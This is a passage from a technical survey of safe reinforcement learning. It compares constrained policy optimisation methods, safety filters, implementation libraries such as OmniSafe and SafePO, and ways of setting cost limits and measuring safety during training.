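PCPO always has an update that meets the predicted limit, so it needs no separate recovery step. However, when it starts from a cost of 40, its total step has a length of 1.6, well outside the trust region, where the cost prediction is less reliable. In PCPO's theory, the possible violation after an update therefore grows with the violation before it. In this example, the error term is 1.8 times as large as it would be for a policy that started within the limit.

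Yang and colleagues found that PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and about 15% more reward, averaged over four tasks. CPO's update problem is infeasible only when the current policy's violation is too large to correct within one trust region. Yang and colleagues overstate this by describing the problem as infeasible whenever the policy exceeds the limit.

Zhang and colleagues' method, FOCOPS, avoids the matrix H altogether. It first works out the best new action probabilities in each state as if the policy could be any set of probabilities, without the restrictions of a neural network. This problem has a neat solution:

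$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{\beta}\right)$$

A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages, λ is the weight on cost, and β controls how far the probabilities move from their old values. The paper uses ν for the cost weight and λ for β, which can cause confusion when reading code. Suppose the old policy is equally likely to choose a shortcut, with both advantages at +1, or a detour, with both at −1. If β is 1.5, the probability of the shortcut rises to 66% with a cost weight of 0.5 and falls to 21% with a cost weight of 2.

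FOCOPS then trains the network towards these probabilities with ordinary gradient steps, leaving out states in which the policy has already changed too much. In principle it should recalculate λ and β at every update, but this takes too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues fix β and adjust λ with the same kind of running total that PPO-Lagrangian uses. FOCOPS removes two of CPO's three sources of error but brings back a multiplier that can lag behind the policy. Users must also choose β, although other values lowered performance by only 7.4% on average compared with the best.

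*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces CUP, which keeps PCPO's two steps but carries out both with gradient descent. The reward step subtracts a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The projection step then minimises the KL distance from the intermediate policy plus a multiple of any predicted cost above the limit, and the multiplier is again a running total. The paper also extends CPO's theory to a less noisy way of estimating advantages, which most implementations already used. Its general bound grows with the number of possible states, so it gives no assurance for a robot with continuous sensor readings.

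In these experiments, CUP finished within the cost limit on all five simulated-robot tasks. PCPO ended with a cost of 175 on the Ant task, where the limit was 103, and 74 on Swimmer, where the limit was 24.5, so the experiments did not reproduce the good results in PCPO's own paper.

CUP's advantage in reward is less certain, because the competing methods may have performed worse than they can. For Humanoid with a limit of 20, Yang and colleagues report returns of 1,067 for CUP, 543 for FOCOPS and 327 for CPO. Zhang and colleagues had reported 4,530 for FOCOPS and 3,953 for CPO with the same robot and almost the same limit. Different training lengths or settings could explain the gap, but beating a FOCOPS run that earned about an eighth of its published return doesn't establish that CUP is better.

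### CRPO: one goal at a time

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) replaces the Lagrange multiplier on cost with a rule for switching between goals. At each update, it measures the current cost and compares it with the limit plus a tolerance, η. If the cost is at or below that level, the update aims only to raise reward; otherwise, it aims only to lower cost. If several costs are over their limits, CRPO picks any one of them to reduce. Each update can use TRPO, PPO or another standard algorithm.

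With a limit of d = 25 and a tolerance of η = 2, CRPO takes a step to increase reward when the cost is 26 and a step to reduce cost when it is 28. It switches immediately, whereas a Lagrange multiplier can keep suppressing reward for several updates after cost falls below the limit. Unlike IPO, which uses a logarithmic barrier, CRPO also works when the starting policy is unsafe.

Xu and colleagues proved that both the shortfall in return and the violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, so halving either takes four times as many updates. An earlier analysis of a comparable multiplier method had shown the violation shrinking only as 1/T^¼, so halving it would take 16 times as many.

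These proofs cover a particular kind of policy step and apply to a policy drawn at random from those that were within the tolerance during training. Benchmarks usually evaluate the last policy, which may come just after a reward step. Because of the tolerance η, a CRPO run could also settle at a cost of 26, as designed, and fail a test that requires 25. A comparison should therefore report η or give CRPO a lower internal limit d, so that d + η equals the limit used for scoring.

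### Sauté RL: showing the agent its remaining budget

All the methods above change the learning algorithm. Sauté RL, from Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, changes the environment instead. It treats the cost limit as a budget for each episode and adds the fraction that remains, z, to the agent's observation. Without discounting, the update is:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{c_t}{d},\qquad z_0=1$$

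With a cost budget of d = 25, five units of cost reduce z, the fraction of the budget remaining, from 1 to 0.8. Another ten reduce it to 0.4, and z reaches 0 when the total cost is 25. If z drops below zero, the environment replaces the agent's reward with a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode. Any standard algorithm can train on this modified task.

The extra number lets the agent behave differently in situations that otherwise look the same. A robot that faces a hazard with its whole budget left can cut across it, but one with z = 0.04 can spend only one step inside without exceeding its budget. An ordinary constrained policy receives the same lidar readings in both cases, so it has to treat them alike.

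Sootla and colleagues tested this by removing z from the observation while keeping the penalty. On a double-pendulum task, the agent became overcautious, left much of its budget unused and performed much worse. On a single pendulum that always started near the same position, removing z did little harm, probably because every episode used up the budget at a similar rate.

One policy can also work for several budgets because the starting budget is part of the observation. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained specifically for those budgets, though a few episodes exceeded the budget. Drawing a random budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode made safety more reliable.

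Sauté RL solves a stricter problem than the usual CMDP because its budget applies to every episode rather than to the average over episodes. In theory, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1 if the penalty is infinite. In practice, training needs a finite penalty, which is another setting to tune. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but at values of 10,000 and above, training became less stable and some episodes went over budget again.

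On Safety Gym tasks, Sauté TRPO exceeded its budget in only a few episodes, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO did so regularly. However, Sootla and colleagues had set the budget to the average cost of plain TRPO. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO limit average cost, so they could meet this budget with little change in behaviour. The experiment shows that individual episodes can exceed a limit on average cost, but it is not a fair test of how well TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO enforce such a limit.

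Sauté RL also does nothing to prevent violations early in training, before the agent has learned to avoid the penalty. Simmer, a later method from the same group, addresses this by changing the starting budget on a schedule. For example, it might raise the budget from 5 to 25 as the agent improves.

An even simpler method, early termination, ends the episode at the first violation or once the budget runs out, so the agent loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. This discourages violations without a cost critic or a multiplier. But if rewards are mostly negative, the agent may seek out violations to end the episode early. Shorter episodes also have less time to accumulate cost, so the training curves make the method look safer than it is. Evaluation should use full-length episodes for every algorithm.

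### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer is an early example. Filters suit hazards that must never occur, such as a high-speed collision, because they act on individual steps rather than an average.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce the reward an agent can earn. It defines a perfect filter as one that allows every action after which the agent can still stay safe indefinitely and replaces all others. An agent behind such a filter can still choose any safe action, so the best policy with the filter earns as much as the best policy that never fails. The proof requires every episode to start in a state from which the agent can stay safe. The guarantee doesn't extend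 to an overcautious filter, which could block actions the best policy needs.

#### The experiments on Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters with Safety-Gymnasium's Car robot. They used a Goal task with a fixed target and four fixed pillars, and a Circle task inside a square wall. Both filters rely on a fallback policy trained beforehand to keep the car away from obstacles.

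- The value-based filter uses a neural network to predict whether the car can stay safe. If the prediction is too low, the fallback policy takes over.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the simulated car comes safely to a near stop.

They trained SAC behind each filter and compared it with CPO and with SAC under early termination, using five seeds. The rollout-based filter had no violations on either task. The value-based filter had some because its network makes errors, but it had fewer than CPO or SAC with early termination. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered ones. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter also learned fastest, perhaps because it wasted less experience on crashes.

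#### Unequal prior knowledge

The rollout-based filter's result is impressive, but the filter had information the other methods lacked. It could copy the car's exact state into a simulator and test what would happen next. At up to 100 simulated steps per action, a run of 100,000 real steps could involve 10 million simulated ones. On a physical car, the filter would need an accurate model of the car and its surroundings, and errors in that model could lead it to allow actions that cause crashes.

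The filters also benefited from earlier training. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps, then compared the methods after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The reported violations exclude any crashes during the fallback policy's training. That training also used the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is more informative than a cost of 0 or 1.

CPO was at a further disadvantage because, as an on-policy method, it needs much more data than SAC, and 100,000 steps is a hundredth of what Ray and colleagues used for the Car robot. It also had 64 neurons per layer to SAC's 256, although the paper describes model capacity as identical. When Oh and colleagues let CPO train to convergence, its return on Goal caught up with the others. On Circle, it reached the level of SAC and the value-based filter but stayed below the rollout-based filter.

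The experiments therefore support the claim that a good filter can prevent violations without reducing the return. They don't show that filtering is a more efficient way to learn safe behaviour from scratch. Showing that would require counting the steps and violations from every stage of training, including the filter's. If a filter has access to a simulator, a fair comparison should also include a planning method with the same access, such as the model-based controllers in safe-control-gym.

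### The families side by side

The theoretical guarantees below assume accurate estimates and exact solutions, which neural-network training doesn't provide.

| Family | What it estimates | What it guarantees in theory | Extra information or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian, PID, ADRC) | Future reward and cost, and current cost | For the basic multiplier, cost within the limit after convergence, but not during training | None |
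| Fixed penalty above the limit (P3O) | Reward and cost advantages, and current cost | Same solution as the constrained problem | A penalty at least as large as the best multiplier, which is unknown |
| Logarithmic barrier (IPO) | Reward advantages and current cost | A result close to the best achievable | A starting policy under the limit |
| Constrained or projected trust-region step (CPO, PCPO) | Slopes of return and cost, and the matrix H | A bound on the violation after each update, often too loose to be useful | For CPO's bound, a current policy under the limit |
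| First-order versions (FOCOPS, CUP) | Reward and cost advantages, and a running price on cost | A similar bound for the exact update | For FOCOPS's bound, a current policy under the limit |
| Switching goals (CRPO) | Future reward and cost, and current cost | Shortfall in return and violation both shrink as 1/√T | A tolerance above the limit |
| Budget in the observation (Sauté RL, Simmer) | Future reward, given the remaining budget | For Sauté RL, every episode within budget if the penalty is infinite | A running count of cost, including after deployment |
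| Early termination | Future reward | No guarantee of meeting a chosen limit | The ability to end an episode at a violation |
| Safety filter | Whether the agent can stay safe after an action | No violations and no loss of achievable return, if the filter is perfect | A model, a simulator or a separately trained fallback policy, and a safe starting state |

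## Choosing a library and checking its implementations

Whoever implements an algorithm from a paper must decide details that the paper's formulas don't specify, such as how to scale the observations, how large to make the networks and what to do with an action that exceeds the robot's limits. These choices differ between libraries, so the same algorithm can get different scores on the same task.

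### The main libraries

OpenAI released Safety Starter Agents in 2019 so that others could reproduce the first Safety Gym results. The package contains PPO, TRPO, their Lagrangian versions and CPO. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *OmniSafe* that OpenAI has not updated it since release and that it depends on TensorFlow 1, a long-deprecated version of Google's machine-learning library. According to Ecosyste.ms' *openai/safety-starter-agents issues and pull requests*, a report of a missing system file and a request for a list of package versions were still open years later. OpenAI also labels Safety Gym an archive and expects no updates. The starter agents are now useful mainly for reproducing the 2019 experiments.

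The Peking University group behind Safety-Gymnasium maintains two newer libraries. One is SafePO, in which Ji and colleagues implement 16 algorithms for single agents and teams, each in its own file. The last change listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Safe Policy Optimization*, a record updated in May 2025, was in March 2024.

OmniSafe is larger, with more than 30 algorithms. They include on-policy methods such as CPO, off-policy methods such as SAC-Lagrangian, offline methods such as COptiDICE, and model-based methods, which learn to predict the environment and use the predictions for planning or training. SourcePulse's *omnisafe*, a summary of the project, lists official tests on Python 3.8 to 3.10.

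The latest full release of OmniSafe is 0.5.0, which accounted for 77% of recent downloads in pepy.tech's *omnisafe*, and a beta version, 0.5.1b0, is also available. As of 19 June 2026, the repository had not changed since March 2025, according to OpenTrain's *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a page about reproducing a paper that uses OmniSafe, which also warns of possible conflicts with newer packages. The March 2025 change came after release 0.5.0, so installing OmniSafe with `pip` and installing it from the repository can produce different code.

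Researchers still use both libraries. *CSPO* compares its new method with eleven others, all run in OmniSafe, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) builds on SafePO. Slow maintenance helps comparisons because papers from different years can use nearly the same code, but users may need an old version of Python to run it.

SafePO's separate files make an algorithm easier to read and modify. OmniSafe's algorithms inherit code from one another, so a reader has to trace a method such as PPO-Lagrangian through several files. Inheritance keeps the shared code identical, which is valuable in a comparison, but a mistake in that code affects every algorithm that uses it. OmniSafe is the better starting point for a broad comparison on Safety-Gymnasium, while SafePO suits a researcher who wants to change one algorithm or study several agents. For CRAX, the suite's own JAX implementations are the natural choice.

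### How data moves through OmniSafe

OmniSafe separates the task from the learning algorithm. At each step, data passes through five components:

1. Parallel copies of the environment produce observations, rewards and costs.
2. An environment wrapper monitors each copy, restarts it when an episode ends and manages its outputs.
3. An adapter prepares the data for the kind of problem the algorithm solves.
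4. The learner collects the prepared data and updates the policy.
5. An action wrapper converts the policy's output into an action that the environment accepts.

Several processes can run this cycle at once. They combine their gradients and regularly synchronise their network weights, so they all train the same policy.

The Sauté adapter turns an ordinary constrained task into a Sauté task, in which the agent sees how much of its cost budget remains. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a robot in PointGoal1 enters a hazard on its first step, earning a reward of 0.02 and incurring a cost of 1. An ordinary adapter passes on the observation, the reward and the cost. A Sauté adapter also appends the remaining fraction of the budget, 0.96, to the observation. Once the robot has exceeded the budget, the adapter replaces the reward with a penalty.

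The learner can be ordinary PPO in both cases. Ji and colleagues say that a user only has to replace the adapter. PPO and its Sauté version can therefore share the same learning code, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in their scores to the changed task. The log must still record the original reward, because a return that includes Sauté's penalties is not comparable with returns that don't.

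### One algorithm name, several behaviours

To check their code, the OmniSafe team compared its standard algorithms with those in Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, two general reinforcement learning libraries. They used Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks but ignored cost. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a documentation page, gives these returns for PPO, with the spread after each average:

| Robot | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
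|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 ± 658 | 2,607 ± 1,416 | 1,781 ± 781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 ± 1,564 | 6,299 ± 1,692 | 5,075 ± 2,225 |
| Hopper | 2,680 ± 922 | 1,835 ± 862 | 839 ± 351 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 ± 608 | 677 ± 190 | 763 ± 170 |
| Swimmer | 113 ± 20 | 38 ± 9 | 274 ± 88 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 ± 1,547 | 3,748 ± 1,833 | 3,304 ± 706 |

OmniSafe's PPO scored highest on four robots, Tianshou's on HalfCheetah, and Stable-Baselines3's on Swimmer. Scores differed sevenfold on Swimmer but were too close to rank on Walker2d. The order also varied for TRPO. On HalfCheetah, Stable-Baselines3's TRPO averaged 7,185 and OmniSafe's 3,313, though the Stable-Baselines3 runs varied widely.

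Ji and colleagues concluded that OmniSafe's algorithms are reliable. The results show that its PPO is competitive, but not that the three libraries implement the same algorithm. The results also don't isolate the effect of the code, because Stable-Baselines3 used different hyperparameters for each robot and OmniSafe used one set for all six. The published table may also contain a copying error, because it lists the same Walker2d average, 3,372.59, for Tianshou's TRPO and its natural policy gradient.

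*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), a larger study, found similar inconsistencies outside safe reinforcement learning. It tested five PPO implementations on 56 games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, while the other two did so in less than 15%. The three stronger implementations also differed significantly from one another on nine games.

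Some of these differences are deliberate. SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents* describes a PPO that doesn't normalise observations or rewards and stops training early on a batch. Tomilin and colleagues' PPO for CRAX normalises observations using a running average and spread. Both are reasonable versions of PPO, but readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only "PPO".

Mixing libraries within one experiment can distort its conclusions. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral decision-making, takes PPO and a version with a penalty in its reward from Stable-Baselines3, but takes CPO and PPO-Lagrangian from OmniSafe. Any difference in score between PPO and PPO-Lagrangian could therefore come from the constraint or from the library. Running OmniSafe's PPO as well would help to separate the two. A new method should likewise share as much code as possible with the methods it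 is compared with.

### CRAX checked against OmniSafe

Tomilin and colleagues compared CRAX with Safety-Gymnasium on the Ant speed-limit task. They used their own PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX and OmniSafe's in Safety-Gymnasium, so the test also compared two libraries. The final returns and costs were similar, but CRAX needed about half as many steps and exceeded the cost limit by less. They identify several differences that could contribute to these gaps.

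CRAX passes every action through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. OmniSafe draws actions from an unbounded normal distribution, and MuJoCo clips them when it applies them to the robot's joints. However, the task calculates the reward's penalty for large actions from the unclipped values. If the policy outputs 2 and the joint accepts at most 1, the joint moves as it would for an output of 1, but a penalty based on the square of the action is four times as large. The untrained agent therefore started at a return of about −175 in OmniSafe and −10 in CRAX. This gap closed as the policies learned to choose smaller actions.

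The simulators also resolve contacts differently, which matters for a robot that moves by pushing its feet against the ground. CRAX and OmniSafe also use different optimiser settings and network sizes. CRAX's policy network has four layers of 32 neurons, and its reward and cost critics each have five layers of 256.

To find out which of these differences made CRAX learn faster, someone could first add tanh to OmniSafe's policy and rerun it, then match the network sizes. Any remaining gap would more likely come from the physics or the optimiser.

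Tomilin and colleagues call the test a sanity check. It is useful because a serious error in the reward, the cost or the multiplier update would probably have changed the final return or cost. But it covers only one algorithm on one task, so it provides little evidence about CRAX's versions of FOCOPS or P3O. This matters for P3O, whose return was about an eighth of PPO-Lagrangian's on PointGoal1 in OmniSafe's published results but almost the same as PPO-Lagrangian's on CRAX's easiest Goal task. An error in either library could explain the discrepancy, but the tasks and training lengths also differ, and the rules for adjusting P3O's penalty may too.

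### Checks to run before a comparison

#### Reproduce a published curve

A good first result to reproduce is one that varies little between runs. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian has a published return of 3,262 ± 80 and a cost of 12 ± 7 on the Ant speed-limit task, so a return of 2,000 would reveal a problem. On PointGoal1, its return is 13 ± 7 and its cost is 26 ± 35, ranges so wide that even a faulty implementation's results might fall within them.

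The settings have to match too. The OmniSafe team obtained these figures with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps, and its sample script uses seeds 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The team recommends running on a CPU because it tested all of its on-policy algorithms on one. The script needs care because it lists robots under short names such as `SafetyAnt`, while the results use full task names such as `SafetyAntVelocity-v1`.

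A difference in training length alone can make a correct implementation appear to fail. Plain PPO on Ant has a published return of 4,296 in the cross-library test, which used about 1 million steps, and 5,978 after 10 million. Comparing whole learning curves is also useful, because two implementations can finish with the same score after learning at very different speeds, as CRAX and OmniSafe did.

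#### Test the algorithm without its constraint

If PPO-Lagrangian fails to match its published curve, the next step is to run plain PPO from the same library. On the Ant task, PPO should earn far more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and incur a cost near 958, out of a possible 1,000. If PPO doesn't match these results either, the fault is probably in the shared learning code, the settings or the environment rather than the constraint handling.

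Another test is to give PPO-Lagrangian a cost limit it cannot exceed. The total cost of an Ant episode is at most 1,000, so if the limit is 1,000 and the Lagrange multiplier starts at zero, the multiplier should stay at zero. PPO-Lagrangian should then learn about as well as PPO. A consistent gap over several seeds would mean that the two implementations differ in more than the constraint.

#### Confirm that costs reach the algorithm

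Costs can be lost between the environment and the learning algorithm. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*, version 0.1.1 fixed a wrapper that restarted environments automatically but omitted the cost. This mistake is easy to make because code written for ordinary reinforcement learning handles only a reward.

A scripted robot can expose errors in how a library records costs. If the script keeps the robot in a hazard for exactly ten steps and safe for all the others, a task that assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step should record an episodic cost of 10. The same total should appear in the environment's raw output, the data that reaches the learner and the final log. One of the ten steps should be the last of the episode, since an automatic restart could drop that step's cost or add it to the next episode. Repeating the test with several parallel environments would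 show whether their costs get mixed up.

#### Check how episodes end

An episode can end because the robot fell or because time ran out. After a fall, the robot can earn no more reward, so the critic should count the future return as zero. At a time limit, the robot could have continued, so the critic should estimate the return that would have followed. If the code treats time limits as falls, the critics will underestimate future reward and cost.

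Logs should include episode length so readers can spot low costs caused by short episodes. In OmniSafe's results for CarButton1, PPO with early termination has a cost of exactly 25.00 with no spread, while PPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 55.5. Ji and colleagues explain that early termination stops the episode when the violation passes its set range, so the 25 reflects that rule rather than the policy's safety.

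#### Fix the software versions

Once the checks pass, the researcher should save the exact set-up and use it for every algorithm. For example, the small project described in Ecosyste.ms' *Safe RL Algorithms* lists Gymnasium 0.28.1, Safety-Gymnasium 1.0.0 and PyTorch 2.0.1 among its requirements. A complete record would also include the Python and MuJoCo versions, the processor type and, for code from a repository, the revision identifier.

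The commands matter as much as the packages. *SB-TRPO* specifies Python 3.8 and gives a baseline command that sets the task, the seed and a cost limit of 0. Running the same code with a limit of 25 would test a much looser requirement. If a package has to change partway through a project, rerunning the reproduction test will show whether the old and new results are still comparable.

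## Setting the cost limit and measuring safety

Researchers usually set a cost limit of 25 and compare it with the average cost of each algorithm's final policy. But a limit of 25 can be too loose to matter on one task and very strict on another, and an average can hide long or severe violations.

### Testing whether the limit is binding

To find out whether a limit is binding, the researcher first trains an agent for reward alone, with the same training budget as the planned comparison, and measures its episodic cost. Tomilin and colleagues did this with PPO on every CRAX task. The costs at level 1 reveal how much work the same limit of 25 requires on each:

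| Task | Episode length (steps) | Cost of reward-only PPO | Cut needed to reach 25 | Cost allowed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 2,000 | 1,153.0 | 98% | 0.0125 |
| Push | 2,000 | 227.7 | 89% | 0.0125 |
| Goal | 1,000 | 100.4 | 75% | 0.025 |
| Reach | 200 | 84.8 | 71% | 0.125 |
| Lift | 500 | 59.5 | 58% | 0.05 |
| Circle | 1,000 | 45.0 | 44% | 0.025 |
| Height | 1,000 | 20.2 | None | 0.025 |
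| Pathway | 2,000 | 15.0 | None | 0.0125 |

On Height and Pathway, where the limit isn't binding, PPO-Lagrangian should match PPO because costs below the limit don't raise its multiplier. It did so on Pathway, with a return of 8,974 to PPO's 8,262. On Height, however, it earned only 2,793 to PPO's 5,230. The cost limit alone can't explain that gap. Some batches may have exceeded the limit by chance, or the two implementations may differ in more than the constraint. Either way, the returns on Height are poor evidence of how well an algorithm handles constraints.

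One unconstrained agent is not enough to show that a cost limit is loose. When Tomilin and colleagues trained SAC for reward alone, its cost exceeded 25 on the same Height task. An agent that has barely learned to move may also incur little cost, which would make a binding limit look loose. It is therefore safer to test with two algorithms and check that both have learned the task.

If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 25 allows one unsafe step in 8 on Reach but only one in 80 on Push, as the last column of the table shows. Changing the episode length without changing the limit therefore changes the safety requirement.

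Testing several limits shows how much reward an agent gives up for each degree of safety. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the return much more than loosening it to 35 raised it. In theory, the best possible policies should show a similar pattern. An agent could toss a coin before each episode and follow either the best policy for a limit of 15 or the best one for 35. Its average cost would be at most 25, and its average return would be halfway between those of the two policies. The best policy for a limit of 25 must do at least as well, so tightening the limit to 15 loses at least as much return as loosening it to 35 gains.

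### Discounted and undiscounted cost

The meaning of a limit also depends on whether later costs count in full. If a robot incurs an average cost of 0.025 at every step, its undiscounted cost over 1,000 steps is 25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{999}0.99^{t}\times 0.025=0.025\times\frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99}\approx 2.5$$

This mismatch of scale can cause errors in off-policy methods that use a cost critic. Dividing the limit by ten corrects it only if costs are spread evenly over the episode. For example, a robot that stays safe for 300 steps and then sits in a hazard for the remaining 700 has an undiscounted cost of 700 but a discounted cost of only 4.9.

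Papers often define the constraint with discounted cost but measure safety with undiscounted cost. Tomilin and colleagues do this, comparing undiscounted cost with a limit of 25, but their multiplier updates use cost per step, so the mismatch is mainly in the written definition. Ray and colleagues use undiscounted cost for both, which is clearer for a benchmark with fixed-length episodes. A limit of zero avoids the problem because costs can't be negative, so the total, discounted or not, is zero only if every step was safe.

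### Measuring cost during training

The most common safety score is the final episodic cost, which is the average over N evaluation episodes of the finished policy:

$$\hat J_C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i$$

Here C is the total cost of one episode. This score leaves out everything that happened while the agent was learning. Ray and colleagues therefore also report the cost rate:

$$\rho_c=\frac{\text{all cost incurred during training}}{\text{all environment steps taken}}$$

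If the average cost per training episode is within the limit d, the cost rate is at most d divided by the episode length. For a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the cost rate is at most 0.025.

Tomilin and colleagues use cumulative violation, which counts only cost above the limit. With K equally spaced measurements of episodic cost during training, it is approximately:

$$V=\frac{1}{dK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;\hat C_k-d\big)$$

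A value of 0.5 means that the agent exceeded the limit by an average of half the limit over all of training. The formula divides by the limit, d, so it can't be used when d is zero.

Three invented runs, each with a limit of 25 and 1,000-step episodes, show how the measures differ:

| Run | Episodic cost | Final cost | Cost rate | Episodes over the limit | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
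| Steady | Always 25 | 25 | 0.025 | 0% | 0 |
| Alternating | 0, 50, 0, 50 and so on | 0 or 50 | 0.025 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Improving | 45 in the first half, then 5 | 5 | 0.025 | 50% | 0.4 |

All three runs have the same cost rate, but only the steady run stays within the limit throughout. The final cost of the alternating run depends on when training stops.

Ray and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of cost rate was potentially controversial. Their main defence was that it corresponds directly to harm, because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. They also argued that a measure should count all cost, not only the excess over the limit, since equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. Cumulative violation counts only the excess, so an agent that incurs a cost of 24 in every episode scores zero, the same as an agent that incurs none. A rate also allows comparisons between runs of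 different lengths, although a very long run can average away a dangerous start. An agent with 100,000 unsafe steps in its first 10 million has a rate of 0.01, which falls to 0.001 if it trains safely for another 90 million, even though the damage on a physical robot would be the same.

They also admitted that a run with large swings in cost, like the alternating run, can have the same cost rate as a stable one, though the stable one is clearly preferable. Cumulative violation detects these swings only if cost is measured often enough. If each measurement averages many episodes, the alternating run scores 25 every time and its cumulative violation is zero. CRAX logs cost once per million steps, or 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so its logs would show slow swings but could miss fast ones.

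Safety during training can differ considerably from the safety of the final policy. On CRAX's level 1 Velocity task, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O all finished under the cost limit but had exceeded it earlier in training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, TRPO-Lagrangian's final policies exceeded the limit by slightly less than PPO-Lagrangian's, but its cost rate over training was slightly higher.

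The final policy is what counts if training takes place in a simulator, but if the agent learns on a real machine, the total cost accumulated during training is at least as important.

### What an average hides

Suppose a policy incurs zero cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 250 in the other 10%. Its average cost is 25, which exactly meets the usual limit. The median is 0, but the 95th percentile is 250, ten times the limit. A policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode has the same average but never exceeds the limit.

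Researchers who care about this difference can train for another kind of constraint. Ray and colleagues list several alternatives to the average, and Sootla and colleagues add the strictest, which must hold with probability 1:

| Constraint | Requirement | Result for the 90/10 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean episodic cost at most 25 | Passes |
| Chance | At most 5% of episodes cost more than 25 | Fails, at 10% |
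| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes at most 25 | Fails, at 250 |
| Almost sure | Every episode costs at most 25 | Fails |
| Per state | Expected cost of the next action below a threshold in every state | Episode totals can't show this |

Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing a plane, where a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough. A car that obeys a lane-keeping rule only on average could be equally dangerous.

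The spread of episode costs is worth reporting even when every method trains for an average limit. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports the share of driving episodes whose cost exceeded the limit of 25 and the share that exceeded 100, which it calls the catastrophe rate. With PPO-Lagrangian on the paper's hardest MetaDrive setting, 39.2% of episodes exceeded 25 and 31.6% exceeded 100. Most violations were therefore severe, which the 39.2% alone would not show. Measuring the extreme tail takes many evaluation episodes, since the worst 5% of CRAX's 128 episodes is only about six.

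#### Long runs of unsafe steps

Two episodes with the same total cost can differ in how the cost accrues. A robot might touch the edge of a hazard eight separate times or stay inside it for eight steps in a row. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that prolonged violations are more harmful. Brief contact also teaches the agent more about where the safe boundary lies. To distinguish prolonged violations from brief ones, they propose measuring the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC).

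One measure of safety starts with the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divided by the episode length. For example, a longest run of eight steps in a 50-step episode gives 0.16. The score is the highest value in each batch of training data, averaged over batches. It is calculated separately for each third of training, and the published results use only the worst 10% of batches.

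Eckel and colleagues also ran tests on Circle2D, a small task in which the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of an unsafe circle. On the hardest level, CPO and an off-policy method called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. They conclude that CPO explored more safely. However, CPO's final policy had an average cost of 8.28, which exceeded the limit of 5, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01.

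EMCC has two weaknesses. First, on-policy methods collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch in these experiments and off-policy methods only one, and the maximum over a larger batch tends to be higher. This makes CPO's low score more impressive but could exaggerate the high scores of other on-policy methods. Second, a method can score low and still behave unsafely a lot. On Safety-Gymnasium's PointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian scored 0.21 in the last third of training and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.58, but SAC-Lagrangian's final policy had a cost of 182 per episode, compared with 75 for TRPO-Lagrangian's. EMCC is therefore useful alongside total cost but can't replace it.

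### Limits at or near zero

A cost limit of 25 makes sense for machine wear or minor contact, but not for hitting a person. *SB-TRPO*, published in December 2025, argues that a positive limit in such cases permits what the designer wants to prevent, so it tests algorithms with a limit of zero.

Standard methods handle a cost limit of zero badly. In Lagrangian methods, the multiplier can rise but never fall, because cost can't go below the limit. An early series of accidents can therefore leave a penalty so high that the agent stops pursuing reward. On hard tasks, CPO often can't reach zero cost within one update, so it spends much of its time on recovery steps, which ignore reward.

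These steps can teach the agent to avoid the task. Suppose the only route to a reward passes through a doorway where one action is safe and another causes an accident. The agent could learn the safe action, but staying away from the doorway lowers cost faster. The paper gives a small example of this kind in which CPO never becomes more likely to approach the doorway, so it never finds the best safe policy.

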